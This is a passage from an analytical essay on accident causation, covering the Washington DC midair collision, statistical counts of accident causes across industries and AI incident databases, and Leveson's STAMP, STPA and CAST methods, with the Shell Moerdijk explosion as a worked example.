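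The helicopter was following Route 4, a low-level route along the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. The tower had asked the jet to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took it across the route. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant keeping clear of it by eye. He had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a line of lights approaching runway 1. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction.

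Component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling are each partly relevant to the DC midair collision. Investigators found no structural or engine failure in either aircraft, so the poor radio reception is the closest thing to a component failure that mattered. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low because several errors within the permitted tolerances had added up, but no part of it had failed. The route had a clear requirements flaw. According to the Associated Press report *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety fixes* (Funk, 2026), it left as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing jet, and only if the helicopter stayed near the riverbank, which the rules did not require. The helicopter crew then failed to identify the jet.

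Perrow's theory explains part of this. The accident needed an unlikely combination of two lost radio phrases and a runway that took only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals, and the jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. But the collision was foreseeable. The NTSB found that several sources of data had shown the risk and that controllers had repeatedly raised concerns, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designed the route and ran the tower, failed to act. The FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts after the accident, so officials could have separated the traffic beforehand. Hopkins would expect this, although redesigning the system is also one of Perrow's remedies.

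The defences against a collision were far from independent:

- The controller relied on the helicopter crew to avoid the jet, so once they had misidentified it, his check was weaker too.
- Darkness and city lights made it hard for both crews to see each other.
- The jet's collision-warning system gave a basic alert but, by design, no instructions to climb or descend at such a low altitude, which was where Route 4 put the helicopters.
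- A tablet in the helicopter could have warned its crew 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets could not receive its sound and the cockpit was too noisy to hear it.

Adding up the defences would have given a very misleading idea of how safe the route was.

Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts fit the evidence best. The normal rules required helicopters and airliners to be 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Applying these rules would often have meant holding helicopters or sending airliners round again, so controllers approved visual separation as early as they could. The NTSB described a "gradual normalization" of this practice. The airport was also very busy. Arriving aircraft were closer than the four miles agreed with the tower about 40 per cent of the time, and controllers sent some jets to runway 33 to make room. Of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part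 of Route 4 over 13 months, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. These were measurable signs of a shrinking safety margin, so the explanation does not depend on hindsight alone.

The Berkeley researchers had chosen American air traffic control as a model of high reliability. One collision does not prove them wrong about the system they observed in the 1980s, but an organisation can evidently lose the habits that make it reliable, or have them in one tower and not in another.

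The Army completed its report in May 2026 and released it on 8 October. It found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", but singled out the two failed radio transmissions. The NTSB's list of causes begins with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on warnings. These conclusions are compatible, but the difference in emphasis matters because clear radio messages might have saved these two aircraft while leaving the route just as dangerous for others.

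Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, objected that the Army had spread responsibility broadly instead of assigning it to individuals. Organisational explanations do have this weakness. In 2023, for example, the regional air traffic control centre asked for fewer arrivals at the airport. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". Particular people decided not to pass it on, and an investigator can ask what they knew at the time.

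Auditors could also have noticed the danger. Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision That Killed 67* (2026) quotes the Army's finding that a working group with the FAA had not discussed near misses or airspace violations. The battalion's safety officer estimated that he spent about 75 per cent of his time on occupational safety, and his latest briefing to aircrew covered slips and falls in winter. His brigade had no system for detecting helicopters that flew too high, although a Defense Department instruction required a programme for monitoring flight data. In November 2024, two months before the collision, inspectors rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant. The NTSB could not find out how they calculated the score, but the inspectors' checklist mainly covered whether the unit had the required programmes, procedures and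 records.

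## What counts of accident causes show

Accounts of single accidents can show that parts, requirements, operators and organisations all contribute to harm, but not how often each does. Since the 1930s, insurers, regulators and researchers have tried to measure this by sorting accidents by cause. Faulty specifications were the most common cause in one well-known count, and organisational causes were the most common in another. An American survey of road crashes assigned 94 per cent of them to drivers. The results differ partly because the systems differ, and partly because the people counting chose different accidents and used different rules for assigning causes.

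### Industrial control systems

The figure most often quoted in favour of requirements flaws comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on failures of industrial control systems. HSE analysed 34 incidents, among them a fatal crushing, an acid spillage and a drilling rig that began to list. It gave each incident one primary cause, named after the stage of the system's life at which somebody went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports the percentages, which correspond to these numbers of incidents:

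| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Specification and design together make up 59 per cent. An article on the trade website IPESearch concludes that most causes of dangerous faults are already in a plant when its owner first switches it on.

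HSE's figures cannot show that requirements flaws outnumber component failures, because every one of its categories is a stage at which people make mistakes and none is for parts that wore out. If a relay sticks and a guard opens while a press is moving, an analyst could blame maintenance for not replacing the relay, or the specification for not requiring a second one. The specification category allows the second choice because, according to IPESearch, it includes "safety integrity" requirements, which set how dependable a protective function must be. Some of the 15 specification incidents may therefore have begun with a broken component.

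The sample is also small. Even if HSE had picked the 34 incidents at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 15 out of 34 would run from roughly 29 to 61 per cent. The lead of specification over later changes, 15 to 7, could also be due to chance. If the two were equally common, about one sample in seven would show a gap at least that wide.

HSE chose the incidents to show that "obvious defects could have been prevented", not as a random sample, and a bad specification illustrates this better than an unpredictable breakdown does. It also kept the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, so all the incidents are over thirty years old, although HSE considered the findings still valid in 2003. The booklet is reasonable evidence that bad specifications cause serious accidents in industry and that an auditor who tests only the hardware will miss these flaws, but it is poor evidence for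 the exact percentage of accidents due to any one cause.

### Spacecraft, computers and medical devices

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at JPL, studied the 87 software errors in the Voyager spacecraft and the 122 in Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers had found these errors during integration and system testing, so none had caused an accident.

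Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to weaknesses in the development process. In about half the cases (52 per cent for Voyager, 47 per cent for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main human error behind such faults was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of these misunderstandings. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

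This is good evidence that dangerous errors in that kind of software come more from requirements than from coding. However, Lutz counted only software errors, so her figures do not allow a comparison with broken hardware or mistakes by flight controllers.

NASA (2023) compiled 55 serious software incidents from aerospace history. It attributed 40 per cent of the errors to absent code and placed only 18 per cent of the incidents within the software discipline itself. Absent code is a wider category than missing requirements because it also covers situations that nobody had anticipated, some of which would count as requirements flaws only in hindsight.

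In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimated that accidents involving computers had killed about 1,100 people by the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed over 90 per cent of the deaths to the interaction between people and computers, about 4 per cent to physical causes and about 3 per cent to software errors. Because he counted deaths rather than accidents, a few disasters strongly affect these percentages. The US Navy's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 killed 290 people, about a quarter of his total. Most of the deaths from software errors occurred in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

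MacKenzie's largest category is broader than operator handling, because it includes confusing displays as well as wrong keystrokes. He also thought his low figure for software could mislead people. Engineers who believe that computers are dangerous take precautions that make the computers safer, but they may relax those precautions, and so make computers dangerous, if a low figure convinces them that computers are safe.

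According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242, or 7.7 per cent, to faulty software. In 192 of these, or 79 per cent, someone had introduced the defect while changing existing software. That share is much larger than HSE's 20 per cent for changes after commissioning, but the denominators differ because HSE's figure covers whole control systems and the FDA's covers only software defects.

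Software looks far more important in another count that the National Research Council cites. Of the pacemakers and implanted defibrillators recalled between 1990 and 2000, 41 per cent were recalled because of software problems. The share is high partly because these products rely heavily on software, and partly because the count is of devices rather than recalls. A flaw in a program is present in every copy, so one recall can cover tens of thousands of devices. Recalls also differ from accidents, because a manufacturer may withdraw a product before it hurts anybody.

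### The figures that blame people

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, attributed 88 per cent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts, 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 per cent to unpreventable causes. He drew on about 75,000 cases from the files of insurers and factory owners. Heinrich assigned each accident either to a person or to a mechanical condition, never to both, even if a worker had slipped beside an unguarded blade. Many of the reports came from supervisors, who had reason to blame the worker rather than a missing guard. Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant, later objected that nobody could check the coding because nobody could find Heinrich's files.

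The aviation figure of 70 to 80 per cent has a different basis. Shappell and Wiegmann's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* says only that earlier studies "implicated" human error in that share of accidents, meaning that it was at least one factor. The same passage compares accidents due "solely" to mechanical failure, which had fallen markedly over 40 years, with those due "at least in part" to human error, which had fallen more slowly. Under these definitions, any accident caused by both a broken part and a pilot's mistake counts as a human-error accident.

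The percentage of accidents involving human error can also rise without people making more mistakes. Suppose an air force has 100 accidents in a decade, 40 purely mechanical and 60 involving human error. If better engines cut the mechanical accidents to 10 and better training cuts those involving human error to 40, the share involving human error rises from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the number of such accidents has fallen by a third.

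The 94 per cent figure comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. NHTSA's 2015 summary assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the surroundings in 2 per cent. NHTSA gave each crash a single critical reason, often the last failure in the chain of events. The summary warned against interpreting this reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. Investigators inspected the vehicles mainly from outside, so they would have missed most hidden defects.

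Companies and officials nevertheless cited the figure for years as the share of crashes that human error causes, and some used it to suggest that self-driving cars could prevent nearly all of them. Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB objected in 2022 that the claim relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that drivers usually made the last mistake before a crash. Replacing drivers with computers would remove those mistakes but could introduce others that no survey of human drivers would reveal.

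### Causes in official transport reports

C. Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow tested the common complaint that accident investigators blame an operator and then stop. Their American study, *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, covered all 114 major accident reports that the NTSB adopted between 1996 and 2004. Holloway and Johnson separately divided the NTSB's statements of probable cause and contributing factors into individual causes and categorized each one.

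One report was about a coach driver who fell asleep at the wheel. One analyst listed two human errors (the driver's failure to rest and a second driver's failure to stop him), two company causes (poor oversight by the coach company and by its parent company) and one design cause (the lack of seat restraints for passengers).

Across all 114 reports, organisations accounted for about half the causes, individuals for just under a third and equipment for about a sixth. Only 15 or 16 reports, depending on the analyst, blamed individuals but no organisation, while 33 or 40 blamed an organisation but no individual. Holloway and Johnson concluded, convincingly, that the complaint was false for these investigations. The study left out the thousands of smaller accidents that receive only a short summary, so it does not show that the complaint is false for those.

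Their categories also do little to separate component failure from requirements flaws, because "equipment" covers both broken parts and poor design. The 21 road accidents have a finer breakdown. The analysts found 85 and 95 causes in these reports. Only 3 and 1 of these were equipment failures, while 12 and 19 concerned design. Even here, a design cause might be a missing seat belt, which made the injuries worse but did not start the accident.

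In the road reports, the percentage for human error also depends on whether causes or reports are counted. Human error made up 31 to 34 per cent of all the causes but appeared in 67 to 71 per cent of the reports. Both figures are correct, so someone could quote the higher one to emphasise the role of drivers or the lower one to play it down.

Johnson and Holloway repeated the exercise on 27 Canadian aviation reports in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*. Canadian investigators list causes and contributing factors together, so the two had to separate them themselves. One analyst counted 53 causes and 35 contributing factors, and the other counted 44 and 71. As a result, human error made up 58 per cent of the causes for one and 75 per cent for the other. When causes and contributing factors are combined, its share is 44 per cent for one analyst and 45 per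 cent for the other. They largely agreed on how prominent human error was in the reports, but not on which items to call causes.

### How the coding rule can decide the answer

Ten invented accidents show how much the choice of counting rule can affect the result. The investigators agree on every fact, including the order in which the factors took effect on the day of each accident.

| Accident | Factors, in the order they took effect |
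|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | component failure, two requirements flaws, operator handling |
| 3, 4 and 5 | component failure, requirements flaw, operator handling |
| 6 | component failure, two requirements flaws |
| 7 | operator handling, two requirements flaws |
| 8 | two requirements flaws, operator handling |
| 9 | component failure, operator handling |
| 10 | requirements flaw, operator handling |

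Three analysts look for the main source of accidents. The first classifies each accident by the factor that started it, the second by the last factor before the harm, and the third counts every factor.

| Coding rule | Component failure | Requirements flaw | Operator handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor that started the accident | **7** | 2 | 1 |
| Last factor before the harm | 0 | 2 | **8** |
| Every factor (30 in total) | 7 | **14** | 9 |

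Each analyst names a different main source, and none of them is wrong. A newspaper could also truthfully report that operator handling contributed to 90 per cent of the accidents, although requirements flaws also contributed to 90 per cent.

NHTSA's critical reason resembles the rule that picks the last factor, which picks operators more often because they usually act late in the sequence. Counting every factor is better for an auditor, who wants to know everything that could be changed, but it gives more weight to whatever investigators describe in most detail. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, give an example from New Orleans, where the NTSB wrote that three bodies had failed to "assess, manage, or mitigate" the risk of ships hitting businesses on the riverfront. A coder could record one factor for each body, one for each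 failing, or nine for all the combinations.

Counting the accidents in which each source appears avoids this inflation, because a source is counted once per accident however many sentences the investigators write about it. The percentages then add up to more than 100, which makes it obvious that the sources overlap.

### Failures and accidents that never enter the count

Even a perfect coding rule can classify only recorded accidents. In a million demands on the two-pump cooling system described earlier, about 2,000 individual pumps would fail to start, but independent failures of both pumps would leave the plant without water only once. The condition missing from the controller's specification would leave it without water 10,000 times. An accident count would therefore consist almost entirely of requirements flaws, because a working second pump would keep nearly all the pump failures from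 causing accidents. If the owner stopped maintaining the pumps for this reason, component failures would soon reappear in the count.

Accident statistics cover only the problems that a system's defences failed to stop. To find the rest, an auditor needs maintenance records and near-miss reports.

Many accidents get little attention. In 2002, Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which covers ships and trains as well as aircraft, received reports of 1,812 accidents and 1,374 incidents. Johnson and Holloway's 27 aviation reports came from seven years of investigations. Investigators choose the serious cases and spend longer on them, which gives them more time to discover poor management. Part of the difference between large and small accidents may therefore come from how thoroughly they are investigated. Medical device failures are even less well documented. The National Research Council cites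 an American government survey of over 1,000 device failures, only 1 per cent of which had been reported to the FDA.

The data on software accidents also has gaps. Leveson found that several official reports on spacecraft losses implicated the software, but the investigators had never examined how its developers worked. Daniel Jackson points out in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that no American agency is responsible for recording fatal accidents due to software, whereas NHTSA records every fatal road accident. If nobody looks for a missing requirement, the accident will probably be counted under another cause.

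Accident counts also leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch studied 66 shipping accidents and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night. That is probably cause for concern, but measuring the added risk requires knowing how many ships sail safely under the same conditions. The inspectors had also filled in a questionnaire about watchkeeping, so they were likely to find problems with it.

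### AI incident databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of harms involving AI. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, greater press interest or all of these, and the database has no measure of AI use that would separate them.

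Researchers have added several coding schemes. One records the system's goal, the method it used and the technical failure behind the harm, and labels each entry "known" or "potential" depending on how well the reports support it. Another, which MIT researchers apply with the help of a language model, records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

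The MIT categories do not correspond to component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A coder would probably classify this as an unintended harm caused by an AI system after release. That classification does not show whether the chatbot departed from its specification, the specification failed to require answers that matched the airline's policy, or somebody had neglected to update the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay in 2024 without having to settle that question, and a journalist could hardly have settled it from outside the company.

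Press reports are also a skewed source of statistics because journalists tend to cover harms that are new, visible or easy to explain. They may never hear of a model that misdirects maintenance crews in a factory, and they seldom report near misses. A ranking of the database's entries would therefore mainly show which kinds of harm reach the news. The database also contains many deliberate acts, such as fraud with faked voices, which are not accidents.

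The database is still useful for learning what can go wrong. An organisation that wants to know how often each source contributes to its own incidents has to keep its own records. Its staff can see the specification, the system's logs and the instructions people received, and they can record errors that someone caught in time. They should write down every contributing factor before choosing a main cause, so that others can use a different rule to choose one from the same facts.

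### What the counts support for each kind of system

For industrial control systems, the incidents HSE studied justify checking the specification and every later modification as carefully as the equipment, but not testing the equipment less. For spacecraft software, the errors Lutz studied and the NASA incidents both point to missing requirements. Their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat because one set came from testing and the other from operation.

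Software changes in medical devices deserve close attention, since nearly 80 per cent of the software recalls in one study involved defects introduced by such changes. Most recalls in the study had nothing to do with software, so a hospital that examined only programs would overlook most of them. Security is an exception to the emphasis on requirements. The National Research Council reports that the overwhelming majority of known security vulnerabilities are coding mistakes, though it attributes their number partly to earlier decisions about programming languages and design methods.

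In aviation, the share of crashes involving pilot error varies with the type of flying. In a 2001 study, Guohua Li and colleagues found pilot error in 38 per cent of major airline crashes, 74 per cent of commuter and air taxi crashes, and 85 per cent of crashes in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Johnson and Holloway's share for individuals is also higher in Canadian reports (50 per cent) than in American ones (37 per cent), which they explain by the larger number of small private aircraft in the Canadian sample. A private pilot usually has no dispatcher, training department or maintenance contractor that could contribute to an accident. Airline accidents involve more organisations, so an auditor of an airline should expect to find weaknesses in several of them.

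At the other extreme, individuals accounted for only 9 to 21 per cent of the causes in the NTSB's pipeline reports and organisations for about 70 per cent, but there were just 11 reports. Drivers usually make the last mistake in road accidents, but design appeared in 43 to 62 per cent of the major accident reports that Holloway and Johnson coded.

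## STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling are different ways of losing control of the same system. Anyone who counts accidents by source has to treat them as competing explanations. An investigator who uses STAMP asks what should have kept the system out of a hazardous state, and why that did not work. Two methods are based on the model: STPA, which engineers use to look for hazards before an accident, and CAST, which investigators use after one.

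### Constraints, controllers and feedback

A *safety constraint* is a limit that a system must stay within to avoid a hazard. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value, and aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Often no single part can enforce the limit just by working correctly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, point out that if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago or New York at 5 pm. Each schedule could be reasonable by itself, so the airlines need a common controller, which is air traffic control.

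In STAMP, a *controller* may be a person, a computer program or an organisation. It gives commands, or *control actions*, to whatever it controls. An actuator such as a valve motor carries out the command, and sensors or written reports provide *feedback*. The controller chooses its next command using its *process model*, which is its estimate of the state of the thing it controls. The process model is a set of stored variables in a program and a mental model in a person.

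A *control structure* is a map of all these loops, one above another. In a chemical plant, a computer adjusts the valves, operators supervise the computer, managers give the operators instructions and training, and a regulator inspects the company. Commands go down and feedback comes up. Leveson also asks what each controller is responsible for, what authority it has, and who holds it to account. The designers have a parallel structure. They have to tell the owner what they assumed about how the plant would operate, and the owner has to tell them when experience contradicts an assumption.

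Component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling each affect a different part of the control loop. If an actuator jams, a component has failed, and the controller's correct command has no effect. If the control algorithm has a requirements flaw, the controller follows its rules exactly and does something dangerous, as the computer at the batch reactor did when it kept the cooling water low. If an operator's mental model no longer matches the plant, the operator gives a command that would be right if the model were accurate. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water because they believed the reactor had enough.

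A flaw in one part of a control loop can cause damage in another. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it brakes to a stop. The simulator's software did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the missing feedback to the software, although a maintenance record would have shown a series of component failures and a manager might have blamed the pilots.

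### STPA on a train door

*STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and identify the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*, meaning the commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may give it when it is dangerous; fail to give it when the system needs it; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop it too soon or too late.

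Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, demonstrates the method on a computer that opens and closes the doors of a train. He wants to make sure that nobody falls from the train, gets hurt by its doors or gets stuck on board in an emergency. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
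- H-2: the doors are open when the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform.
- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

The control structure for this example is a single loop. The door controller sends a command to an actuator, which moves the doors, and sensors send feedback to the controller. To operate the doors safely, the controller needs information about whether the doorway is clear, the train is moving, the train is at a platform, and there is an emergency. For each command, the analyst then considers the four ways it could be unsafe.

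| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | In an emergency evacuation (H-3); when the doors have closed on somebody (H-1) | When the train is moving or away from a platform (H-2) | Before the train stops (H-2); late in an emergency (H-3) | In an emergency, before the doors have fully opened (H-3) |
| Close | Before the train moves off (H-2) | When somebody is in the doorway (H-1); during an evacuation (H-3) | Before passengers have finished getting on and off (H-1); after the train moves off (H-2) | Before the doors have fully closed (H-2) |

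The table omits doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop because, although passengers would miss their station, none of the three hazards would occur. A railway that counted inconvenience as a loss would have to add this entry, so the losses chosen in the first step limit what analysts can find in the later steps.

Engineers turn each entry into a requirement by reversing it. For example, the controller must not command the doors to close while somebody is in the doorway. In the fourth step, they ask why it might do so anyway. One likely reason is that its process model shows the doorway as clear when it is not, and Thomas gives two explanations for this:

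- *With a failure.* The doorway sensor breaks and continues to report that the doorway is clear. Engineers could require the controller to detect a broken sensor and treat the doorway as occupied.
- *Without a failure.* The designers never provided a signal from the doorway, perhaps because they expected passengers to finish boarding within a fixed time. Every part works as specified. Engineers would have to require the missing signal, since making the existing parts more reliable would not help.

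A fault tree could contain both scenarios, but an STPA analyst has to examine the feedback path even if nothing on it is likely to break. Thomas complains that fault-tree analysts find causes from their own experience and use the tree only to record them. He cites a tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that left out the possibility that an air traffic controller would not notice a warning on the screen. One omission shows only that analysts can miss things, so experiments that compare the methods are a better test.

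### What Thomas's formal version adds

An analyst who fills in the table by hand still has to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous. Thomas's formal version generates them. He writes each unsafe control action as

(S, T, CA, C),

where S is the controller, T states whether it gives or withholds the command, CA is the command, and C is the context. One example is (door controller, gives, open, train is moving).

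The contexts come from the conditions mentioned in the hazards. For the "open" command, Thomas uses three conditions: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. These make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts, which a program can list. Engineers then judge which are hazardous. Thomas judges that opening the doors is hazardous in the four contexts in which the train is moving and in the one in which it has stopped away from a platform with no emergency.

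The program can then derive the specification. Let HP mean that giving a command in some context leads to a hazard, HNP that withholding it does, and R that the specification requires the command in that context. A safe specification must satisfy

HP ⇒ not R, and HNP ⇒ R.

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no specification can satisfy both rules, and the program reports a conflict. A fire on a moving train could cause such a conflict, because people might fall out if the doors opened but would be trapped if the doors stayed shut. Thomas suggests avoiding the conflict by changing the train so that passengers can escape into the next carriage, and his tables assume that they can. The same kind of check finds contexts in which a safety rule prohibits a command the train needs to do its ordinary job.

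The results still depend on the engineers' judgements. Thomas marks it as safe to withhold the "open" command from a train that has stopped away from a platform with no emergency, whether or not somebody is in the doorway. But by his own H-1, doors that close on a person are a hazard wherever the train is. If he had marked the case with somebody in the doorway as hazardous, the program would have reported another conflict, since opening the doors there creates H-2. A program can make sure that somebody considers every row, but it cannot check the answers or supply a condition that the hazards leave out. For instance, none of Thomas's conditions specifies which side of the train the platform is on, unless engineers define "at a platform" to include it.

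The tables also grow quickly, because ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 contexts. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Thomas (2013) adds ways to simplify large tables and applies the method to a steam valve in a nuclear power plant.

Even a complete table does not prove that a system is safe. At a workshop described in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson said that hazard analysis by any method can find problems but cannot prove that there are none.

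### CAST on the Shell Moerdijk explosion

*CAST* (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) starts with the physical process at the bottom of the control structure and works upwards. The investigator identifies each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, and the beliefs and circumstances that made those actions seem reasonable. The investigator then looks for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.

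Leveson's 2026 article applies CAST to an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Her earlier *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written for a European Union exercise, gives more detail. She took the facts for both analyses from the Dutch Safety Board's investigation.

Operators were restarting a reactor unit after workers had replaced its catalyst. They warmed the unit by trickling hot liquid ethylbenzene over the catalyst pellets, with a flow of nitrogen to help spread it. The nitrogen flow was too low and the ethylbenzene flow was unstable, so some pellets stayed dry. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst in these dry areas, where too little liquid flowed past to carry the heat away. The reaction accelerated and produced gas.

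Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. An automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Within two minutes the pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar, too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. The blast injured two people and threw debris 800 metres.

Leveson concludes that none of the protective devices failed, because they worked as designed until the vessels burst. The design contained two constraints, to keep liquid out of the flare and to let gas escape, but the device kept the liquid out by preventing the gas from escaping.

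The control system's behavior makes it less certain that nothing failed. The system reset itself after the first alarm for a very high liquid level but not after the second, and the outlet stayed closed. Leveson's 2026 article treats the missing reset as a design decision, but her earlier analysis quotes the Safety Board's finding that the reason for it was "unclear" and calls for a close examination of the software. If the specification required a reset both times, the software did not meet it.

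At about 21:00 the panel operator saw that the temperature was rising too slowly, and about half an hour later he added more heat. His screen showed the temperature but not how fast it was rising, and the fluctuating graphs made the rate hard to judge. Neither he nor his team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, because the job comes up only every three or four years. Alarms had sounded throughout the shift, as they had in previous restarts, so the two men thought them normal. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the explosion.

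The plant's computer gave them little help because its designers had set it up for normal production. IChemE advises companies to design control systems that keep a process stable during start-up as well.

The work instructions omitted two important numbers. The first was the design book's heating limit of 30°C per hour. Without it, the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C per hour. The second was the nitrogen flow the unit needed, which the designers had calculated as 475 kilograms per hour. The flow that night was only 240. After the accident, Shell found that the unit needed about 1,700, so operators who followed the design would still have supplied little more than a quarter of the necessary nitrogen.

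Leveson writes that the operators acted "appropriately or at least understandably". "Understandably" is easier to defend than "appropriately". Shell taught its operators to stabilise, slow down or stop a process that went outside its limits, yet the panel operator let the temperature rise faster than even the agreed 50°C per hour. But the instructions did not give him the critical limits, and everyone around him considered this part of the restart harmless.

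Shell's designers, safety staff and managers all believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk* also reports that this belief came from a 1977 test with the catalyst then in use. Shell later chose a different catalyst after tests that did not include ethylbenzene. In 2011 the supplier changed its production process, which left considerably more of certain chromium compounds in the catalyst. It did not tell Shell, because the product still met the agreed specification, although Shell could have deduced the change from the safety information sheet. In 2014 Shell's risk screening assumed that the catalyst still had the same properties, and nobody tested it in a laboratory.

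Shell had already received a warning in 2010, when a reactor of the same design at Nanhai in China overheated during the same heating phase, reaching a temperature hundreds of degrees above what the designers had thought possible. Shell's investigators attributed this to a hydrogen leak, and nobody re-examined the belief about ethylbenzene. The managers at Moerdijk judged process safety mainly by the number of leaks, which had fallen, but that number could not reveal a dangerous reaction inside a vessel.

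Dutch inspectors mainly checked that a company had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether staff used them, partly because resources were limited. Shell Moerdijk's safety management scored among the highest in its group, and the inspectors recorded only one violation there between 2010 and 2014. Companies with good scores needed less supervision, so the inspectors' good opinion of Shell reduced the feedback that might have corrected that opinion. In 2011 they rated the plant's identification of hazards as only "moderate", but they did not return to see whether it had improved. Like the Army inspectors who gave the helicopter battalion 94 per cent, they had measured whether a safety system existed more than whether it worked.

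The Safety Board had already published these facts before Leveson's CAST analysis, and she praises the Board for looking beyond failures. Her analysis adds a list of questions that the Board's report left open. She asks why managers assigned operators with no experience of this restart, why the unit had no emergency stop button, and why Shell's central engineering group approved instructions that lacked the required limits. Investigators who had used CAST from the start would probably have asked the people involved these questions, though nobody can tell how useful the answers would have been.

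A CAST analysis does not assign blame, which is a matter for the courts. In 2019 a Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million for the Moerdijk explosion and a separate leak of toxic gas, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019). The court found that the company had not taken sufficient measures to prevent such an incident.

### Can any accident count against the model?

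Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk states that in STAMP "the root cause of all accidents is the same", namely that the control structure was inadequate to prevent the loss. Critics can object that a cause shared by every accident doesn't explain why any particular one happened. If a meteorite destroyed a well-run plant, for example, an analyst could still attribute the loss to inadequate control. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) similarly describes accidents in Leveson's thinking as "invariably attributable to design error".

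Defenders can reply that an accident model helps people decide where to look, and should be judged by what it helps them find. No accident could refute the AND and OR gates of a fault tree either. The specific claims in a CAST analysis can also be false. For example, Leveson suggests that the panel operator added heat partly because his screen did not show the rate of temperature rise. Investigators could disprove this by finding that he had worked out the rate himself, and they could test the general idea by giving operators a display that shows the rate in a simulator.

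The objection is right about the general statement, which is true by definition and should not be a finding in an accident report. A useful finding names the constraint, the controller that should have enforced it, and the evidence that the controller could have done so. Shell's failure to question its belief about ethylbenzene after Nanhai meets this standard, but the panel operator's failure to open the emergency pressure relief does not, because the Safety Board thought opening it would probably have made no difference.

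### The lack of probabilities

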